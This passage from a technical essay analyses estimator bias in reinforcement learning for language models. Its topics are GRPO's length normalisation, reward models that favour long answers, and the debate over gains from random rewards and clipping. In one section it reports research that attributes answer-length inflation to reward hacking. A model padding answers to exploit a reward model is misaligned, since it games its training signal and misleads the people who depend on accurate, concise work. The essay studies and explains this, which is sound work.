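where Â is the estimated advantage of the action, and μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of Â − φ in the batch. The program divided the first term by σ̂ but not the correction. Suppose the two terms should average (3, 0) and (0, 4), for a total of (3, 4), and σ̂ is 4. The program returns (0.75, 4), which is 26 degrees off. Dividing both terms by 4 gives (0.75, 1), which is shorter but points the right way.

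Tucker and colleagues made that one correction and compared three algorithms over ten seeds: Q-Prop as published, the corrected version, and TRPO, a standard method without the special baseline. On HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, the published version did best, and the corrected version did about as well as TRPO. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, there was almost no difference. The bias in the code had produced the improvement that Q-Prop's inventors attributed to unbiased variance reduction.

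Tucker and colleagues found a different bias in the program for another method. The program fitted its baseline to the current batch, then used it on that same batch. A sufficiently flexible network could memorise every return in the batch, so that the difference between each return and the baseline was zero and the policy had nothing to learn from. The biased program performed best on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah. The method's inventors had also reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude. Tucker and colleagues got a comparable reduction with an ordinary baseline that ignored the action, because the program's original value function had fitted poorly.

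An investigator who had used either program as the "unbiased" side of a swap would have compared two biased estimators. Testing the code on a problem with a known gradient before the rerun is therefore worthwhile. In the corridor with two exits, the exact gradient at even odds is −0.025. Averaging 120,000 episodes there gives a standard error of 0.001, small enough to reveal a scale error of 12.5%. The test problem should have at least two parameters, because a gradient with only one can't rotate, and a fault like Q-Prop's would look like a harmless change of scale.

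## Response length in language-model training

A misplaced division is also behind a dispute over why language models write longer answers as training continues. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1-Zero model by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first, and the model's answers grew steadily longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that people often interpret this growth as a sign of better reasoning, such as going back to check earlier steps.

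Answers may grow longer during training because longer answers are correct more often. The reward may also be higher for longer answers regardless of whether they are correct, or the algorithm may lengthen answers even though the objective does not favour longer ones. Shorter answers would earn less reward under the first two explanations but not under the third.

### Dividing by answer length

For each prompt, GRPO samples G answers y₁ to y_G, scores them, and maximises

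J_GRPO = E[(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)],

where Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, Rᵢ is its reward, and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of its t-th token divided by the old one. The clip function limits that ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. All tokens in an answer share its advantage Aᵢ, so on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1, each token has weight Aᵢ/|yᵢ|, apart from the common factor 1/G.

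The true gradient does not divide by answer length. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so REINFORCE gives every token the full weight Rᵢ − b, where b is the baseline, however long the answer is. Liu and colleagues derive this and conclude that neither the answer length nor the standard deviation belongs in the formula.

Suppose that half the answers to a prompt are right and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens. The update therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly, although both answers received the same reward. For right answers the weights are +0.01 and +0.001, so the update favours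 the short one.

On average, this has the same effect as changing the reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a long wrong answer or a short one, and each answer has its own parameter. The correct gradient makes both less likely at the same rate, but GRPO's gradient raises the long answer's share of the wrong answers from the first update.

Whether answers should get longer overall is less clear. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so right and wrong answers have equal total weight in opposite directions. If the same parameters set the length of every answer, and right and wrong answers had the same spread of lengths, their effects on length would cancel on average. For the average length to grow, right and wrong answers must differ in some way. For example, the model may be able to detect problems that it will probably get wrong, and write more on those.

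Prompts on which every answer fails put no pressure on response length, because all their advantages are zero. Prompts on which all answers fail or all succeed are common. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets and got both right and wrong answers for only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other.

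Dividing by the standard deviation scales the advantages of all the answers to a question by the same factor, so it doesn't favour long answers over short ones. It does give more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which could affect length indirectly if hard questions need longer answers.

### Removing both divisions

Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the standard deviation and replaces the answer length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using competition problems from the MATH dataset. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for drift.

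Answers got longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. When the reward's improvement slowed, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's levelled off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the two methods had similar accuracy, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. Liu and colleagues found the same difference in length with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had first received extra training on mathematical text.

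This is good evidence that GRPO's normalisation caused the late growth. The reward, data and starting model stayed the same. Accuracy also held up, so the new estimator was not just a weaker optimiser. But the experiment removed both divisions at once, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from removing the division by length. Shen and colleagues also point out that Dr. GRPO's gradients have higher variance, which a full comparison would need to control for.

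Other studies compare the length of wrong answers before and after training, which is weaker evidence. Suppose a model fails 40 easy problems with 200-token answers and 20 hard ones with 600-token answers. Its wrong answers average 333 tokens. If it then learns to solve 30 of the easy problems, the average rises to 467, although no answer has changed in length. Comparing two estimators at similar accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

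Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Under GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while right answers grew slightly. When the researchers trained only on right answers, lengths stayed roughly constant. They attribute the growth to giving every token in an answer equal credit and dividing that credit by the answer's length. Equal credit alone is harmless here, because REINFORCE also gives every token the same weight when the reward depends only on the finished answer. Leaving out wrong answers changes much more than the division by length, so the experiment shows that training on wrong answers causes the growth, but not why.

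In a small check on 100 school mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) reports that GRPO's wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens during training, while right answers stayed at 212. Neither study found that right answers got shorter, although dividing by response length should encourage this. Something else may be lengthening them, or the model may not control the two lengths separately.

The same division appears in programs for PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method from which GRPO takes its clipping. PPO's published formula sums the tokens' contributions, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined divided by answer length. They suspect the division was carried over from pretraining, where every sequence fills a context of fixed length and dividing only rescales the loss. Two of the five implementations came from projects that had used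 PPO to reproduce R1-Zero's growth in answer length. Because their code contained the same fault, their results do not rule out the division as a cause of that growth.

Liu and colleagues also studied self-checking, which people had linked to longer answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero, already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

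### Reward models that prefer long answers

Growth in length has a different history in chatbot training. There, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on three tasks: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversation (RLCD).

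| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against starting model, reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other improvements by sorting answers into 20-token length bands and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from moving into longer bands. They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on how close an answer was to a target length, and the resulting models won about as often as those trained with the reward model.

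Language models simulating human annotators judged these comparisons, and they may favor long answers too. However, length alone did not determine their judgments. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only reward did, but won only 48% and 52% of the time, respectively.

The correlations are the most direct evidence against the reward, because they compare sampled answers to the same prompt and involve no policy update. If reward and length followed a joint normal distribution, the highest-scoring of eight WebGPT answers would be about one standard deviation longer than average (the correlation of 0.72 times 1.42, the expected maximum of eight standard normal draws). Best-of-n selection would therefore lengthen answers without any policy training.

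The estimator may also have contributed, since Singhal and colleagues used TRL, one of the five libraries in which Liu and colleagues later found the division by length. But the result changed sharply when Singhal and colleagues kept PPO and changed the reward. They balanced the Stack preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained a new reward model on it. After PPO with this model, answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and the simulated judges preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. Balancing worked less well on RLCD, where the correlation fell only to 0.62, and on WebGPT, where the new reward model predicted preferences barely better than chance.

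Stopping length growth by changing the reward does not show that the original reward caused it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO with a reward model lengthened Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales the rewards to discourage needless length kept them at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. The paper attributes the growth to reward hacking, which is plausible. But a reward that discourages length could also offset an estimator bias toward longer answers, so the unmodified reward needs to be tested separately.

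### Comparing a short answer with a long one

An investigator can take a long correct answer, cut the repetition but keep every step that matters, and score both versions under the training reward. If the long version scores higher, the reward favours length itself. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers that separate the quality of the content from its wordiness. They use the pairs to train better reward models, but such pairs could also test an existing one. The pairs are more informative than a correlation between length and reward, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

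Liu and colleagues' reward gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, regardless of length. If the designers wanted concise answers, the reward is misspecified, as it was for the maze robot, which earned the same reward however long it took to escape. But the reward doesn't favor longer answers either, so a steady increase in length must have another cause.

The comparison has to include every term in the reward. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) allowed text answers of up to 32,768 tokens and subtracted up to 0.3 from the reward when an answer ran into the last 4,096 tokens of that limit. Two correct answers in the required format therefore earn the same reward only if both are shorter than 28,672 tokens. Beyond that point, the shorter answer earns more.

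Shortening a finished answer also doesn't show whether the model needed the extra length to find it. A model that has to be brief from the start may solve fewer problems. The objective would then favour longer answers, even though a correct answer and its shortened version receive the same reward. The investigator therefore needs to score both the edited answers and a policy that writes short answers from the start.

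Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained language models by reinforcement learning with length penalties of different strengths. In many of their settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then flattened or fell. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The policy with shorter answers was therefore better on those problems, though a comparison of J would have to use the training prompts. With Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty did as well as or slightly better than the best penalised one.

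Some of the extra length was useful. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that the most common answer kept becoming more accurate as length grew, even where average accuracy had stopped improving, while individual answers varied more around it. Extra length could therefore help a system that takes a majority vote but hurt one that gives a single answer.

### Averaging over tokens instead of answers

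DAPO, another variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight before its advantage is applied. *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that DAPO's way of combining tokens differs from Dr. GRPO's only by a factor that all the answers in a group share. DAPO therefore removes the preference for long wrong answers over short ones within a group.

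Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balanced Aggregation* that averaging over tokens introduces a different bias. Suppose right and wrong answers have the same total advantage, but right answers average 300 tokens and wrong ones 900. The wrong answers' tokens then have three times the total weight. The true gradient has the same imbalance, because the log-probability of a longer answer has more terms, so the imbalance may make training less stable without being estimator bias. The remaining bias comes from dividing by the group's total length, which gives less weight to prompts with long answers.

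The confusion can lead to the wrong fix. Averaging within each answer reduces the per-token penalty on long wrong answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, attributes this effect to token averaging and recommends averaging within each answer first. A reader who followed this advice would restore the division by answer length that Dr. GRPO removes.

Accuracy depends little on whether the loss is averaged within answers, as in GRPO, or over all tokens. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks. The average scores for the three sizes were 35.9%, 42.8% and 51.8% with GRPO, and 36.5%, 42.6% and 51.9% with token averaging. Huang and colleagues trained each of two models on two training sets. Token averaging reached the higher peak in three of the four combinations, but averaging within answers finished higher in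 three of the four. The final differences were between 0.8 and 2.7 percentage points. Similar benchmark scores are therefore no evidence that two estimators have the same effect on length.

### The same division can shorten answers

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) is a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole answer and clips the answer as a unit. Its ratio is

s = [π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]^(1/|y|),

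and differentiating it brings out the factor 1/|y| again. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, GRPO lengthened its answers and GSPO shortened them, with the same settings apart from the loss.

The researchers attribute the difference between GRPO and GSPO to the balance between right and wrong answers. In GRPO the two roughly balance, so the researchers consider the length bias "not very significant". GSPO's clipping discards far more tokens, and with the limits they used it discards more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones. The researchers also suggest that high accuracy shortens answers under GRPO and low accuracy lengthens them. But accuracy alone should not change this balance, since the advantages sum to zero at any success rate.

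Liu, Yin and colleagues cancelled the division by length by multiplying each answer's loss by its length. Answers then grew faster than under GSPO, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was up to 2.9% higher for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to 6.9% higher for a 30-billion-parameter model. Correcting for length shortened answers in Dr. GRPO but lengthened them here, so one cannot tell from the direction of the change whether the estimator is biased.

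Response length also depends on the training prompts. With GSPO, the vision-language model's answers got shorter when it trained only on a set of mixed science questions and longer when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that the added problems need more complex reasoning, which would make longer answers more likely to earn the reward.

### What the division leaves unexplained

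A conclusion reached with GRPO can survive correcting the estimator's length bias. Mu and colleagues trained one model only on right answers and another only on wrong ones. Limiting answers to 8,192 tokens, the limit used in training, lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 3.8 points for the model trained on right answers and 5.3 points for the other. They took this as a sign that right answers help a model fit its training conditions. But GRPO's division by answer length encourages longer answers when a model learns only from wrong ones, which could also explain the larger drop. When they repeated the experiment with Liu, Chen and colleagues' corrected estimator, the drops were 3.7 and 4.9 points. Their conclusion held, though the difference between the drops shrank by about a fifth. That change may be noise, because repeated evaluations of a similar model on the same benchmark varied by up to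 0.8 points.

GRPO's division by response length explains only part of the growth in length. Answers also grew under Dr. GRPO, which removes that division, while the reward was rising, so the division cannot account for the early growth in that experiment. Longer answers may have been correct more often at that stage, but the two rising together doesn't show that one caused the other. For example, the model could have learned to give complete answers in the required form, which would raise both length and reward.

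A more precise experiment would remove only the division by length, keep the division by the standard deviation, and follow the same prompts throughout training. At each checkpoint, the investigator could ask the model for shorter answers and measure how much less reward those answers earn. If shorter answers earned less than longer ones early in training but just as much later, better reasoning could explain the early growth in length but not the later growth.

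## The dispute over training on random rewards

When answers grow longer during training, either the reward or the estimator could be the cause. To tell which, the training program can ignore what the model writes and reward each answer by coin flip, giving 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected reward J is then 0.5 for every policy, so its gradient is exactly zero. If the model still changes in the same direction in run after run, the reward cannot be the cause.

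In 2025, researchers trained a language model with random rewards and found that its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21 points. They attributed the gain to clipping, GRPO's cap on how far an update may change the probability of a token. Other groups ran similar experiments and disagreed about whether clipping was responsible, whether the score rises consistently, and whether the rise reflects any gain in mathematical ability.

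### A known gradient

With random rewards, the exact gradient is known without any computation, even for a large language model. The intended behaviour is also easy to score, because right and wrong answers both score 0.5. The reward is misspecified by the definition used so far, since it ranks right and wrong answers equally, but it cannot explain a preference for either.

The argument holds only if the coin flips are independent of the answers and the objective has no penalty for drifting from the reference model, since that penalty would make J favour the reference model. The argument would not work with a reward for wrong answers, because policies that give more wrong answers would earn more reward.

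The gradient is zero only on average, so a single run still wanders and an investigator has to average over many seeds.

Noise can also shift average behaviour when the estimator is unbiased. Suppose a model begins its answers in one of two ways, with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15, and one parameter sets the log-odds between them. A random update raises or lowers the log-odds by 0.25 with equal chance. The unlikely opening then has a probability of 0.185 or 0.121, which averages 0.153, slightly above the original 0.15 even though the average log-odds are unchanged. Researchers should therefore compare a suspect estimator with an unbiased one whose updates are equally noisy, rather than with a baseline of no change.

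Training on coin-flip rewards reveals only some of an estimator's faults. GRPO divides by answer length and by the standard deviation of the rewards, but neither division biases the gradient when rewards are random, because the advantage then averages zero for answers of every length. Clipping is the main remaining possible source of bias. Even if training on random rewards left performance unchanged, the division by length could still cause bias when rewards depend on the answer.

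### Why a cap on the ratio favours likely tokens

For a single token, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), with ρ = π_new/π_old,

where A is the answer's advantage. The gradient is A∇ρ, except that it is zero in two cases: when A is positive and ρ is already above 1 + ε, and when A is negative and ρ is already below 1 − ε.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, work out the average of this gradient under coin flips. Let μ be the probability that A is positive times its average value when it is. Then the average gradient is

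- −μ∇ρ if ρ > 1 + ε,
- 0 if ρ is between the two limits,
- +μ∇ρ if ρ < 1 − ε.

Positive and negative advantages cancel between the limits. Above the upper limit, the program discards updates that would raise the token's probability and keeps those that would lower it. Below the lower limit, it does the reverse. Clipping therefore pushes a token that has left the range back towards its old probability. The calculation assumes that the advantage A is independent of the probability ratio ρ. This holds if the program uses each answer in only one update per batch, because the earlier updates then depended on other answers' coin flips.

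The cap leaves more room for likely tokens to rise, because a token can gain up to ε times its old probability before the cap takes effect. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.02 reaches the cap at 0.024, a gain of 0.004. A token with probability 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the cap never limits that token's rise.

The two openings show how this becomes a preference. The unlikely one starts at 0.15, with limits of 0.12 and 0.18. Noise that moves its log-odds by 0.25 either raises it to 0.185, above the upper limit, or lowers it to 0.121, still within the range, so clipping counteracts the rise but not the fall. The same noise moves the likely opening from 0.85 to 0.815 or 0.879, both within its limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Over many batches, this tends to make the likely opening more likely. If both openings started at 0.5, their limits would be symmetric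 and clipping would favour neither.

### A gain of 21 points

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using GRPO with no drift penalty. For each batch, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems from the DeepScaleR training set. They split these 1,024 answers into eight updates of 128 and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

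The untrained model scored 49.4%. After 300 steps, training with true rewards had raised the score by 29.1 points, and training with rewards assigned by coin flip had raised it by 21.4. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports smaller gains, 24.6 and 15.8 points, from an earlier release of the results. At 70% accuracy, a test of 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so chance variation in the test score cannot explain gains of this size.

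Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of reward. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 all eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, while a probability of zero changed nothing. At 0.001, about one problem in 63 has any rewarded answer, so a typical batch would contain a single problem with a non-zero advantage.

Shao and colleagues point out that training on coin flips can't work just because most of the rewarded answers are correct. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so answers that score below the mean are penalised. Since the rewards are random, if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too.

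Their explanation starts from the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so 65% of the time, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training with rewards assigned by coin flip raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, which accounts for roughly half of the gain.

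The results on individual problems are similar. At step 150 of the coin-flip run, accuracy was 65.0%. The model had switched to code on 142 of the 175 problems it had first answered in words, and its accuracy on those 142 had risen from 23.9% to 69.0%. This rise accounted for 64 of the 78 additional correct answers. On problems where the model used code both times, accuracy fell slightly.

Shao and colleagues then induced the habit directly, without training, by making the model begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. This raised its score by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't normally write code for these problems, by 21.6 points. This could explain why random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. If training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, accuracy improves only when that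 tendency leads to correct answers.

That explains how the drift affects the score, but the cause of the drift is still uncertain because noise could also lead a model to write more code.

### Switching clipping off

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. The first was to delete it from the program. The other two made only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. One of these used all 1,024 answers in each update, and the other cut the batch to 8 problems, which gave 128 answers.

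In the first runs they show, only training with clipping raised the accuracy and the share of code within 650 steps. The average probability of the sampled tokens also rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, as the explanation predicts.

The appendix repeats the comparison over several seeds, with less clear results. Clipped runs improved consistently. Unclipped runs showed no meaningful improvement on average, but those with clipping removed from the code varied widely, and some reached high accuracy. The runs with altered batch sizes were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates.

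The difference in the number of updates matters because random changes to the model accumulate over training. If these changes are independent, an eighth as many updates move the model only about 35% as far (1/√8). Averaging each update over eight times as many answers also makes the random changes smaller, unless the optimiser rescales them. These stable runs may therefore have stayed flat either because they had no clipping bias or because the model hardly changed.

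Deleting clipping from the program keeps the number of updates the same, so it is the better comparison. But clipping also limits large updates, so deleting it adds noise as well as removing the bias. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability may have accidentally reinforced useful behaviors in some runs. The ablation is evidence that clipping makes the gains more reliable, but it does not show that the gains require clipping.

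### Unbiased estimators that stayed flat

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, changed the whole estimator, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO. REBEL takes pairs of answers and fits the change in their relative log-probability to the difference between their rewards. When rewards are coin flips, that difference averages zero for every pair, so the best fit is no change.

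RLOO and REBEL improved the model when the rewards were true and left its performance flat when they were random. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably in either direction with random rewards. GRPO, for example, raised accuracy on one seed and lowered it on another.

An unbiased estimator should produce flat curves like these, and the improvement under true rewards shows that the updates were large enough for the model to learn. The GRPO result is harder to interpret because one rise and one fall do not establish a consistent direction, and extra noise could produce both. If half of 16 answers get heads, GRPO gives each answer an advantage of +1 or −1, while RLOO gives +0.53 or −0.53. At the same learning rate, GRPO's random steps could therefore be nearly twice as large as RLOO's, before any division by answer length or rescaling by the optimiser.

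Oertell and colleagues also ran a much simpler experiment, a two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, here with the same expected reward. REINFORCE did not push the agent towards either option, but GRPO shifted it towards whichever option was more likely at the start. This agrees with the calculation for the two openings. It is also good evidence that the bias comes from the algorithm, because the bandit involves no language, code or pretraining. The experiment cannot show how large the bias is in a model with billions of parameters.

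### Clipped runs that got worse

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same settings as Shao and colleagues but reached a different conclusion in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, published at ICLR 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR several times with clipping and several times without. The model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping was active on at most 0.2% of tokens, and about 0.1% on average.

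They also tightened the cap, with six runs at ε = 0.15 and six at ε = 0.1. At each setting, some runs failed to improve. The successful ones reached about 70% regardless of the cap. If the bias from clipping produced the gains, stronger clipping should have produced larger, faster or more frequent ones.

Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that clipping is too weak to matter. They split the clipped objective into an unclipped part and the correction that clipping makes, and show that with their settings the first is on average at least 17 times as large as the second. But when rewards are coin flips, the unclipped part is noise with an average gradient of zero, so its size is a poor guide to its effect over many updates. Independent noise accumulates with the square root of the number of updates, while a correction in a constant direction accumulates in proportion to it.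 A correction 17 times smaller than the noise would catch up after 17² = 289 updates, or about 36 steps at eight updates per step. The true ratio may be much larger than 17, and the correction may not keep its direction, so this calculation does not show that clipping matters, only that the bound cannot rule it out.

Their entropy measurements are more informative. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible answers, fell in clipped runs and rose in unclipped ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to noise. They show that random updates to a policy with two options raise entropy on average if one option has a probability above 0.824, as with the openings that have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. They examined 500 training questions, and 358 had answer distributions uneven enough for this to happen.

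Accuracy rose in some runs where entropy fell and in others where entropy rose, so a drop in entropy is not enough to explain the gains. On a harder training set of past AIME problems, training with clipping lowered entropy while accuracy fluctuated or fell. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping makes the policy more concentrated and training more stable but does not supply a learning signal.

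They suggest instead that strong models benefit from random rewards because they lose less to wrongly assigned rewards. If n of the G answers to a problem are correct, true rewards would give those answers a total centred reward of n(G − n)/G. Coin flips lose all of it on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The loss is smaller at 14 only because the total was smaller to begin with, and in both cases the correct answers are left with an average advantage of zero. The formula for the variance helps to explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

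### Comparing the three studies

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size setting | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Random rewards with clipping | Consistent gains | One seed up, another down | Some runs up, some down |
| Random rewards without clipping | No average gain, wide variation | RLOO and REBEL flat | Often up |
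| Effect of clipping on the policy | Higher token probabilities | Drift to the likelier option in a bandit | Lower entropy |

All three studies agree on the last row, although they describe it differently. A policy that gives more probability to what was already likely has lower entropy. Shao and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues about whether this concentration raises accuracy and whether clipped runs reliably improve.

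Oertell and colleagues' settings could explain some of the differences. Their learning rate was five times smaller, so their GRPO runs should have drifted less at each update. Chen and colleagues add that Oertell and colleagues limited the model's answers to 1,024 tokens, a quarter of its context window. A model that writes long code might run out of space, which would make writing code less useful.

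The number of updates per batch also matters. Shao and colleagues made eight updates on each batch, and clipping could take effect in seven of them. In a run with fewer updates per batch, it could take effect in fewer, whatever the value of ε.

These differences do not explain the conflict between Shao's group and Chen's, because Chen's group used the same learning rate, batch size, group size and cap as Shao's. Chen and colleagues say that the earlier study left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen models are sensitive to such details. But Shao and colleagues report using Qwen's official system prompt, which contains that instruction, so the prompts may not have differed in this way. The groups did use different software, and neither group isolated its effect.

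Chance could also explain the disagreement, since two careful groups could easily see different patterns in a handful of runs. Suppose the final accuracy of runs with the same settings has a standard deviation of 10 points. With six clipped and six unclipped runs, the 95% interval for the difference in their averages would extend about 13 points either way. Detecting a true difference of 10 points would take about 16 runs of each kind, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

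Neither side has withdrawn its explanation. The first version of Shao and colleagues' abstract left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of their February 2026 revision attributes the gains to clipping bias. The ICML conference version, *Spurious Rewards*, keeps that explanation and recommends random-reward runs as a control for other experiments.

### Memorised test problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason why the drift might improve accuracy. The paper reports signs of contamination, meaning that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included MATH-500 problems. If so, making the model more confident could help it recall memorised answers.

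To test this, Wu and colleagues made a set of arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation, which the model could not have seen. They trained the model with GRPO under correct rewards, coin-flip rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for a common wrong answer. Only correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond its original ability.

Contamination could explain why strengthening the model's existing behavior raises its score on this benchmark. It does not explain why training on coin flips changes the model, because J is then the same for every policy, with or without contamination. Wu and colleagues' result could therefore be correct whether clipping or noise causes the change.

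The clean problems are also a different type of problem from those in MATH-500. A habit of writing code might help with competition problems and do little for long calculations, even if the model had memorised neither. The paper's GRPO objective also includes a drift penalty, which would have kept the randomly rewarded models near their starting point unless its weight was zero.

AIME 2025 appeared after the release of all the models that Shao and colleagues trained. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random coin-flip rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but the gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, while true rewards kept a clear advantage. This is consistent with memorisation, though each AIME set has only 30 problems. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it was not simply recalling answers. When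 they retold the problems with a different story, it stopped using code. The model may have memorised types of problem along with a method for solving them.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, because such rewards also improved a distilled Llama model. But their paper describes the Llama family as uncontaminated in one passage and says in another that this model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, which weakens this evidence. They also did not get similar gains from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which they describe as potentially contaminated, and this does suggest that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains.

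*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the mechanism inside the model and links certain layers to a switch from reasoning to memorisation. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. This assumes much of what the study sets out to explain, because a model that had started using a better method would also correct some of its earlier wrong answers.

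### A low starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several reinforcement-learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, for comparing trained models with weak baselines. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model with a standard prompt or a few worked examples, which require no additional training.

Shao and colleagues' own appendix shows how much this matters. They tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts:

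| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy | Answers the grader could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt from another evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Prompt from a popular training framework | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Training on coin-flip rewards raised the model's score from 49.4% to 70.8%. Prompting with the Latin text raised it to 68.8% without any training, only two points less. Training on true rewards raised it to 78.5%, nearly ten points above the best prompt. The comparison slightly favors prompting, because trying many prompts on the test set will turn up one that does well by luck. But three other prompts also beat the default by 6 to 14 points.

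The starting score is low partly because the grader could not read some of the answers. If those had been right as often as the readable ones, the default prompt would have scored 62.6%. Format cannot be the whole explanation, since the Latin text produced fewer readable answers than two of the other prompts and still scored highest.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) call for more reliable and standardised evaluation for reasons like this. But the share of the model's answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%, and that change needs an explanation even if a better baseline showed that a prompt could have produced the same score.

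### Separating the push from the noise

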